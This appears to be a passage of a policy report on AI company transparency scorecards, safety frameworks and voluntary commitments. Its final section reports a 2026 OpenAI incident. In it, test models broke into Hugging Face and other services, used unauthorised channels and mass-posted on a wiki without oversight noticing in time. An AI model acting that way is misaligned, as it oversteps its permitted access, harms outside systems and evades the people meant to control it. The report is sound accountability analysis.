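| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and environmental effects | 26% |
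| Which products, firms and governments use the model | 29% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| How the company releases and updates the model | 69% |
| Safeguards for people and firms using the model | 75% |

Companies facing copyright lawsuits have a reason to say little about their training data. Google told Wan and colleagues that exact computation figures, combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed the computation used in their final training run, so the figures are missing for the models that probably used the most.

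Companies also publish less about risk than about capability. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability test results, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help sell a model, while risk results can help someone sue the company. Milgrom's salesman also picks out the data most favourable to him. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score comes from the model having seen the answers.

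IBM scored 95, the highest total in the index's three editions. Its score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers, but IBM is a poor guide to what frontier developers could do. It reported that one of its Granite models cost $10 million in total, a tiny sum by frontier standards, so it may have had fewer valuable secrets to protect. IBM and the two next-highest scorers, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers may ask harder questions because they take on some of the risk when they build a product on someone else's model.

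The largest American developers scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a scorecard can discourage a big company from publishing almost nothing, but it will not lead the company to publish much more than its rivals.

### Whether companies publish less than before

The Stanford index's average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. That fall overstates the decline in transparency, because the 2025 edition replaced or changed 91 of the 100 indicators, often making them stricter, and added companies that had not taken part before. Of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, seven scored lower in 2025, though they were also scored on the new indicators. Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18 and OpenAI from 49 to 35.

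Better evidence of a decline is that some companies stopped disclosing facts they had previously published. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, but in 2025 it named no supplier. AI21 Labs stopped reporting the training computation, energy use and carbon emissions it had disclosed a year earlier. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. Some companies clearly became more secretive, though the averages may overstate the change.

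Stelling and colleagues found a similar change in two safety frameworks that the companies rewrote during the study. In its August 2025 version, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several promises and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had given twice the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of "substantially accelerating" in one of its thresholds. It kept the phrase but removed the number. Neither company clearly explained why. Both changes came before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so the law's penalties can't fully explain them, though the companies may have expected regulation.

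Stanford and SaferAI collected the evidence for their studies before SB 53 took effect, so the studies can't show what the law has changed. The Future of Life Institute published one edition of its scorecard before then, in December 2025, and another afterward, in July 2026. Between the two, Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+, OpenAI's fell from C+ to C and xAI's fell from D to F, while Anthropic stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind at C. The grades are an imperfect measure of the law's effect because they cover much besides publication, and because the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military work by the second edition.

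The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that all except xAI had weakened earlier promises to pause development. A fuller framework can therefore contain weaker commitments. A better test of SB 53 would apply the same list of indicators to these companies' documents from 2025 and 2026, and compare the results with those of companies the law doesn't cover.

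### Common and rare promises in safety frameworks

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), METR compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind without scoring them. It has since added other companies and last updated the comparison in December 2025. The frameworks generally name the threats the company worries about, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and provide for tests during training and before and after release. Most also include plans for internal and external oversight and for updating the framework. METR notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields rather than only catastrophes, while xAI and Magic rely unusually heavily on numerical benchmarks.

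Companies agree much less on the details. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. Low scores are not surprising, because the criteria come largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop risk management.

| Element | How the twelve companies scored |
|---|---|
| A procedure for deciding whether to develop or release a model | 10 scored at least 50% |
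| A description in words of unacceptable harm | 8 scored at least 25% |
| Internal audit | 5 scored above zero |
| A senior executive responsible for risk | Only Anthropic scored above 25% |
| A management committee for risk | Only G42 scored above 25% |
| A process for finding unfamiliar kinds of risk | Nobody scored above 10% |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | Everybody scored zero |

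METR counts plans for oversight as a common element, but seven of the twelve companies do not mention internal audit. Both can be true because a company can say it intends to explore oversight without naming anyone to do it.

The lack of a promise not to interfere seems especially serious, because an outside evaluator gives the public little extra assurance if the company can edit or suppress the evaluator's report. In the joint METR exercise described earlier, the four developers gave up any veto over the final public report, which suggests that such a promise is practical.

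Measures against loss of control are also weak, with a median score of 6%. This is partly because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable model will stay under control. Anthropic, for example, promises to develop an affirmative argument that its models are safe but does not explain how. It would be unfair to judge this gap as harshly as a missing audit committee, which a company could set up in a few months.

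To separate what is feasible from what is merely desirable, Stelling and colleagues combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion. The total was 54%, three times the median, and a company could in theory reach it by copying its peers' practices. On governance alone, the combined score was 75% against a median of 20%, so most companies could make large improvements there in the same way.

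### Why the rankings differ

Five companies appear in all three scorecards.

| | Stanford index, 2025 | SaferAI, 2025 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 35 | 33% | C |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 41 | 20% | C |
| Meta | 31 | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | 14 | 16% | F |

Anthropic ranks first and xAI last in every scorecard. This agreement is some evidence of a real difference, because the scorers used different lists and evidence. It is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because the Future of Life Institute graded safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, although the institute's own panel did the scoring. Anthropic also leads OpenAI by only one point in SaferAI's ratings, which require a lot of judgement.

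Google scores higher than OpenAI in the Stanford index largely because it discloses more about the sources of its training data and about how it releases models. But OpenAI leads by seven points to three on the ten indicators for risks and safeguards built into the model. Readers worried about catastrophes should probably give those ten indicators more weight than the total does, while readers worried about copyright might give them less.

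The order of Meta and Google DeepMind also differs between scorecards. SaferAI rates Meta one point higher, crediting it for describing how particular catastrophes could happen and for promising to watch for new dangers after release. It marks Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead, partly because its panel also considered safety research and support for outside researchers. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard with a broader scope, had given Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, according to Stelling and colleagues.

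Changing a scorecard's weights can change the ranking even if every score stays the same. SaferAI gives equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. If governance were left out, OpenAI would lead with about 33%, Anthropic would have 29%, and G42, an Emirati company that ranks third, would fall behind Meta and Google DeepMind. If the treatment of risks counted double instead, Google DeepMind would pass Meta. No set of weights is obviously correct, so small gaps between companies mean very little.

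The choice of standard affects the scores even more. In an early audit, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence compared companies with 42 recommended safety policies and found that none met more than 82% of them. No company scored above 34% in SaferAI's later ratings. These scores were lower because SaferAI used a more demanding list.

### Words, conduct and writing to the test

The most serious objection to document audits is that they reward companies for what they write. A company could score well for a precise danger threshold set so high that no model would ever cross it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a company may do more internally than it publishes or may ignore its own promises. They reply that frameworks exist partly so that outsiders can hold companies to account. A low score therefore means that the framework, taken at face value, probably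 describes inadequate risk management.

That answer is reasonable for low scores but does less to justify high ones. On 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers. Companies with less capable models may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to carry them out. SB 53 adds to this difference because its penalties for breaking a framework apply only to large frontier developers.

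The Future of Life Institute tries to take companies' conduct into account, which is more informative than reading their policies alone. Its reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a critic from speaking. But most of the institute's evidence comes from the companies, and it has to assume that their official reports are true. It also acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or merely publishes little about them.

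Companies can also tailor their answers to the scoring. Wan and colleagues gave them a sample answer for each indicator, and IBM copied the format in almost all of its answers. AI21 Labs gained 19 points after seeing its draft score. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as much as those whose reports the researchers wrote. That gap probably reflects both effort and a real difference in openness. On six indicators that depend on publicly available material, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the others.

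When a company publishes a fact only to gain a point, such as the name of its computing supplier, the public still learns that fact. Eight of the 13 companies in the Stanford index now describe how they protect model weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of those disclosures. A study of the 2023 White House commitments had found far less public evidence on the subject. A promise added to a company's framework to gain a point, such as "we will conduct audits", is less useful because the public learns nothing from it until somebody checks whether the audits happened.

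Even factual indicators have loopholes. The Stanford researchers may award a point to a company that says it does not have a figure and names the supplier that does. They introduced this rule because a developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy those computers used. The rule is fair to the developer, but it lets a company earn a point for energy use without the public learning how much energy it used.

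### Who does the scoring

The scorers have their own opinions and connections. SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that it then ranked third. One of the Stanford index's authors helped write the EU's Code of Practice, and another co-founded the AI company Together AI. A third joined Google in October 2025, before the index was published, though the team says it had already settled the scores. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which gave it access to models and let it use them for free. None of this shows that anyone adjusted a score, and the researchers disclosed these ties themselves. But people who know enough to judge frontier developers have often worked with them, so completely independent scorers may be hard to find.

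The Future of Life Institute's views affect its choice of indicators more directly. Its "information sharing" indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could publish every test it ran and still look worse for rejecting that policy. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest but accepts that their backgrounds shape their judgements.

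Readers can correct for a scorer's views only if they can see how the scorer reached each result. SaferAI published a reason, with quotations, for each of its 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and some of its reviewers' comments but keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C came from unanimous Cs or from a mix of As and Fs. The Leverhulme Centre made its scores easiest to challenge by publishing a spreadsheet in which readers can enter their own scores and see how the totals change.

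## Whether companies kept their voluntary commitments

Scorecards mostly measure what companies have written down. Checking whether companies do what they wrote is harder, and it matters most for promises that no law enforces. Since 2023, frontier developers have made four prominent joint promises to governments. If those promises changed the industry, they did so by becoming norms, which firms follow partly because others expect them to and react when they don't.

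Three things would show that a promise has become a norm. Other firms adopt it. Firms keep it even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, such as by delaying a release or losing a lead over a rival. When a firm breaks it, other people object strongly enough that the firm has to explain itself or change course. Adoption by more firms is weak evidence on its own, because signing a document takes little effort and a company may be promising only what it already does. Whether firms keep a promise that puts them at a disadvantage is the most informative test but also the hardest to apply, since outsiders rarely hear about the releases a company delayed.

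### Four sets of promises

| | Companies | Main promise | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Test models, protect them and report on them | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Publish a safety framework and keep risks below its limits | February 2025, for the framework |
| September accord, 29 September 2026 | 6 | Set up four layers of controls and audits | None at signing; dates agreed in December |
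| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | 10 | Allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents | None |

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the first seven signers as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight promises. They would have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find flaws ("red-teaming"), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and reward people who report weaknesses. They would also help users recognise AI-made audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press at the time that the commitments called for some outside oversight but didn't detail who would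 audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

Eight more companies joined in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple joined in July 2024. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best one. Under the July wording, a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders might never have had to do anything.

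In Seoul the companies went further, each promising to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They also promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Of the four documents, this one could require the most of a company, because keeping the promise might mean abandoning a finished model.

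The Paris Call is much lighter. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It sets no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A company could refuse every request for outside testing by claiming that testing was not "appropriate".

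### What the September accord adds

The accord takes up one page, plus a page of signatures. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, as did Elon Musk for xAI, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and President Trump. Nearly all of the text is in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), and the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the operative wording. Each company promises four things:

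- "robust internal controls" that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways";
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
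- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" and that they would take them whether or not the law required them to.

These promises concern the parts of risk management where companies' published frameworks have been weakest. Most of the twelve frameworks SaferAI scored in 2025 did not mention internal audit. In that respect, the accord is better targeted than the 2023 commitments, which ranged from model security to cancer research. But it does not specify how often an auditor must visit, what they may see, or what makes them independent.

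The accord also does not require companies to publish anything about their audits. The companies wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence, but the auditor reports to a board committee, and the public would have to trust what the committee says. Illinois, by contrast, will require companies to publish a redacted version of the audit.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta conceived the accord and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). He described it as a start that "the whole industry could come to", but it has not yet spread that far. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed, although both had signed in 2023 and in Seoul. xAI stayed out of the 2023 commitments but has since signed twice.

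It is too early to judge how much the accord will burden its signers. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. The accord had no deadlines at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House announced some on 3 December, after its AI task force met with the six companies. By 31 December 2026 each company should have an internal safety team, an external auditor, and a published roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

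These dates make the accord easier to check. On 1 January a journalist can ask six companies for the name of their auditor, and a refusal would be some evidence that a company hadn't hired one. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could hire one on time and still have no completed audit a year later.

If a company misses a deadline, the response will have to come from public opinion or the White House. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Trump left the Federal Trade Commission off his list of agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, though it could pursue a company that advertised an audit it never commissioned. California can also fine a large developer that writes the four layers into its published safety framework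 and then doesn't follow them. A company that wants the accord to remain only morally binding therefore has a reason to leave it out of its framework.

Observers disagree about how much to expect from the accord. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes it as in many ways a positive step towards a standard of self-regulation, though it leaves other questions open. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. People close to the agreement also differed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting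 responsibility" for safety.

### What the 2023 signers could show

The evidence on the oldest promises is much better. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signers on what they had done by the end of 2024. They divided the text of the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, for a total of 480 decisions. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis did not count.

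Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team then settled the rest. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements largely to the wording of the promises. The companies had committed, for example, to "protecting children", without saying from what. The researchers decided to credit any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta therefore got the point for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

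The average score was 53% and the median 50%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Indicators | What the companies could show |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk named in the commitment |
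| Sharing information | 4 | All 16 belonged to a suitable forum; only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with government |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | Average of 17%; 11 companies scored zero |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | Average of 34%; 8 companies scored zero |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | Average of 92%; 14 companies got full marks |
| Public reporting | 7 | All 16 reported capabilities; all but Apple reported inappropriate uses |
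| Research on risks to society | 4 | Only Google and Inflection showed that they gave safety teams real authority or resources |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |

Companies scored lowest on their commitment to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, but the lower figure fits the scores they list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, and eleven companies earned none. Google and Amazon scored lower than the leaders, so they must have earned one point each. The total is eight of a possible 48 points, or about 17%.

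The high score for marking AI-made content is misleading because half of the companies made no audio or image models and received all four points anyway. Those points were worth 13 percentage points of a company's total. The other eight companies still averaged 84%, the best result for any commitment. Many of them used a technical standard that the industry had developed together, so each could follow it without greatly weakening its competitive position.

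The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The first seven signers averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments already fitted the first group's business better. Inflection's score supports this and suggests that the kind of company matters more than how early it signed. Inflection was among the first seven signers but never joined the Forum, and it scored 37%, below the September group's average.

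Signing therefore spread much further than evidence of action. As in the Stanford index, companies readily reported capabilities, which help sell a product.

### What public evidence can't show

A score of 53% means that the researchers found public evidence for 53% of the indicators, not that the companies kept 53% of their promises. Seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish evidence. A company could guard its model weights very well and still score zero on weight security, and it may have good security reasons for saying little. However, each of the three weight security indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

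A high score also doesn't show that a company did anything because of its promise, since the study has no measurement from before July 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI would have tested their models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies signing future commitments publish a report six months later on what they did for each one, and especially what they changed. None of the signers of the September accord has promised to publish such a report.

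The commitments also fit some companies poorly. Scoring a firm on how it guards model weights makes little sense if it mostly uses models that other firms built. If the researchers had left out indicators that did not apply, some of the low scorers would have scored higher, and some would have lost the points they automatically received for marking content.

In the first year, hardly anyone checked whether companies were keeping their commitments. In July 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signers what they had done, and six replied. It found progress on red-teaming and on marking AI-made content but less on sharing information and public reporting, and Wang and colleagues largely agree. The White House set up no procedure for following up, so a company that did nothing had little reason to expect a reaction.

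### Government testing since 2024

More companies have agreed to let the government test their models since Wang and colleagues collected their evidence. At that time, only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing information with government, because they had agreed to let a government institute test their models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do the same in May 2026, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Their agreements allow the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate their models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). This brings the total to five companies, including xAI, which never signed the 2023 commitments.

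But companies may have agreed because they feared the government, which would make their agreement a poor example of a norm. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points to the administration's use of export controls against Anthropic and argues that a programme is "voluntary" in name only when the government punishes companies that decline its requests. Companies that fear a regulator can still run good tests, but that doesn't show they would continue them under a president who did not ask.

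Outsiders also know little about what the companies have agreed to. In August 2026 the White House said it had completed a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that discussed the framework at the White House that week. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy. Laboratories that haven't seen the framework can't adopt it, and outsiders who haven't seen it can't object if a company breaches it.

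In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, by then renamed to fit the president's term "super intelligence", had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This added a concern about independence, because a good test result will reassure people less if politicians can influence the tests.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because signers promised to publish a framework by February 2025. Among the largest developers, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one before the summit. In March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of which had signed in Seoul. They included Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Cohere, Naver and G42. The eight signers missing from the list included Mistral, IBM, Samsung and Zhipu AI.

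This is the clearest case of a commitment spreading among companies. Several published their documents in the last days before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline prompted them to publish. But a sixty per cent success rate is not high for a promise to publish a document, and the companies that missed the deadline faced no visible consequences.

xAI met the deadline only with a draft. It said it would issue a revised version within three months, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that it had not. The final version came in August 2025, with the softer promises that SaferAI noticed.

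### Late reports on new models

In the best-known dispute, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. A six-page card followed about three weeks later, and a fuller report came 34 days after the release. Google told the news site TechCrunch that it regarded the March version as "experimental" and published such versions to get feedback before the full launch.

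In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, which objected to the delay and to the lack of information on whether outsiders had tested the model. Google told *TIME* that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute rigorously checked its models. It also said that the institute had received the model only after its public release.

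Google has a reasonable defence based on the wording of the Seoul commitments. The signers promised to assess risks before deployment and to be open about how they do it, but they set no deadline for publishing a report on each model. The parliamentarians have the better argument about the commitments' purpose. A safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether to use a model, and by late April the public had been using Google's for a month. The label "experimental" also describes Google's intentions rather than the model's risk. California's law may not fully close this gap, because it exempts access given mainly for development or evaluation, and a company could try to claim that exemption for an experimental release.

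Other companies have reported late or not at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August, after safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticised the omission. Criticism from rivals is fairly good evidence of a norm, since it shows that people in the industry thought developers were obliged to publish these reports. The evidence would be stronger if the critics had no interest in embarrassing a competitor.

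The reactions probably had some effect. Google published the model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day it released the model in November 2025. But SB 53 was due to take effect six weeks later, so Google may have been preparing for the law.

### Frameworks that companies rewrote

Companies can change their voluntary frameworks whenever they like, and most have. Some changes made the frameworks stricter. For example, in September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers for which it sets thresholds. Other changes loosened the frameworks, and the reasons companies give for these usually involve competitors.

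In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone loses influence without making the world safer. That is sometimes true, but the exception weakens the promise most under strong competition, when people most need it.

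Anthropic's record shows that voluntary commitments can lead a company to adopt costly safeguards, but also that the company can weaken those commitments. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. The filters cost money and sometimes blocked harmless questions, and no law required them. But about a week before it had to meet the matching security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

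In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the central promise of its framework, which was not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that a unilateral pledge no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic instead promised regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, a change that made it more open but less bound by its own commitments.

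The Future of Life Institute found that, within a short period, four of the leading developers loosened their promises to pause. Because several companies did this, it is more accurate to say that a promise to pause never became a norm than to call each retreat a breach. Publishing a framework did become a norm, at least among the largest firms. This is mainly because a framework takes a few people some weeks to write, while a pause could lose a company its place among the leaders.

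Defenders of revision are right that the early frameworks were guesses about models that did not yet exist, and that a company unable to change its thresholds would set them very loosely or ignore them. Revision is much less harmful if the company explains each change and keeps the old version available. The justification that SB 53 requires may not add much, since a company can just write that its competitors are less careful.

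### From promises to laws

Legislators have copied some of these promises closely. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish a framework, much as the Seoul commitment did, and its transparency reports resemble the public reporting that companies promised in 2023. Voluntary practice made the law easier to pass because legislators could answer complaints about cost by pointing out that the companies already did most of what it required. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025 on much the same grounds. It also had a commercial reason to do so, as DuPont did when it supported limits on CFCs.

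American legislators wrote into law only the voluntary commitments that companies were already keeping. They left out the promise not to go ahead with a model whose risks exceed the company's limits, although the EU's Code of Practice includes it. Companies have since weakened that promise.

The opposite reading is that voluntary promises helped the industry avoid stricter rules. The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force, and the White House said it would pursue bipartisan legislation. More than three years later, Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. Duball describes the September accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. On the day of the signing, Trump said the government would not support calls for "guardrails". In August 2025, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat companies as compliant with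 state rules if they had voluntarily signed the EU's Code or a testing agreement with a federal agency.

The companies' behaviour doesn't entirely fit this reading. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites the White House commitments as one of the framework's "building blocks". By September the company was calling for mandatory national legislation, according to TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026). Part of OpenAI's motive may be to get one mild federal law instead of several stricter state ones, but a company that only wanted delay would have had little reason to publish a detailed proposal while Congress was divided.

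The promises companies made in 2023 and 2024 did not prevent state legislation, since California, New York and Illinois all passed their laws afterward. The promises' effect on Congress is much harder to judge, because members were already deadlocked before the September accord and might have passed nothing even without it.

The accord could still affect future legislation. If the six companies meet their deadlines, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. Other states could learn from those audits what access auditors need and how much the work costs, but they will learn very little if the findings go only to the companies' boards.

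## OpenAI's 2026 security incidents and the response to them

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability gained unauthorised access, without being told to, to several outside systems, including Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data sets. The model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI used only internally. The incident is an unusually well-documented example of how a frontier developer discloses bad news under pressure, because OpenAI, Hugging Face, outside researchers and California's Attorney General have all since published parts of the story.

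### OpenAI's first account

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The public did not learn whose agent it was until 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken in while looking for the answers to a test.

The post was prompt and clear about the main fact, but it omitted that OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. Its headline presented the two companies as partners addressing an incident. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, called the post "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Two days later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating. On 24 July OpenAI said it would publish a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026).

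On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had got into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and into a few more during other tests. It had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. It also said that the more capable of the two models involved was a research prototype it had never intended to release, so SB 53 did not require a transparency report on it.

The accounts differ on who alerted whom. In July OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity. In August it said that an alert on 19 July had started an investigation, that staff had connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and that OpenAI had then notified the platform. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told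 it about the attack. KQED reported that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI made the connection. The difference matters because a company that finds its own escaped agents has better monitoring than one that hears about them from a victim.

### What OpenAI had known since May

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a full technical report, revealed much more. In late May an internal team had seen an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel and going online when it should not have been able to. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not recognise the significance of this. They fixed the problems they knew about and let the tests resume, and within a week the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

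Another warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI admits that it should have responded faster to some early signals and that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. The version of that system OpenAI used by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

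More incidents came to light in September. On the 4th, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had left about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks.

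Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations by 30 September. That is far more than the handful of accounts it described in July, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the notices also cover cases in which a model may have slowed down or otherwise harmed a website without breaking in. OpenAI had also spent two more months looking for incidents.

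| Date in 2026 | What came to light | Who learned it, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was communicating and going online without permission | An OpenAI team, from observing the agent |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity during a test | OpenAI's on-call staff, from a monitoring alert |
| 16 July | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | The public, from Hugging Face |
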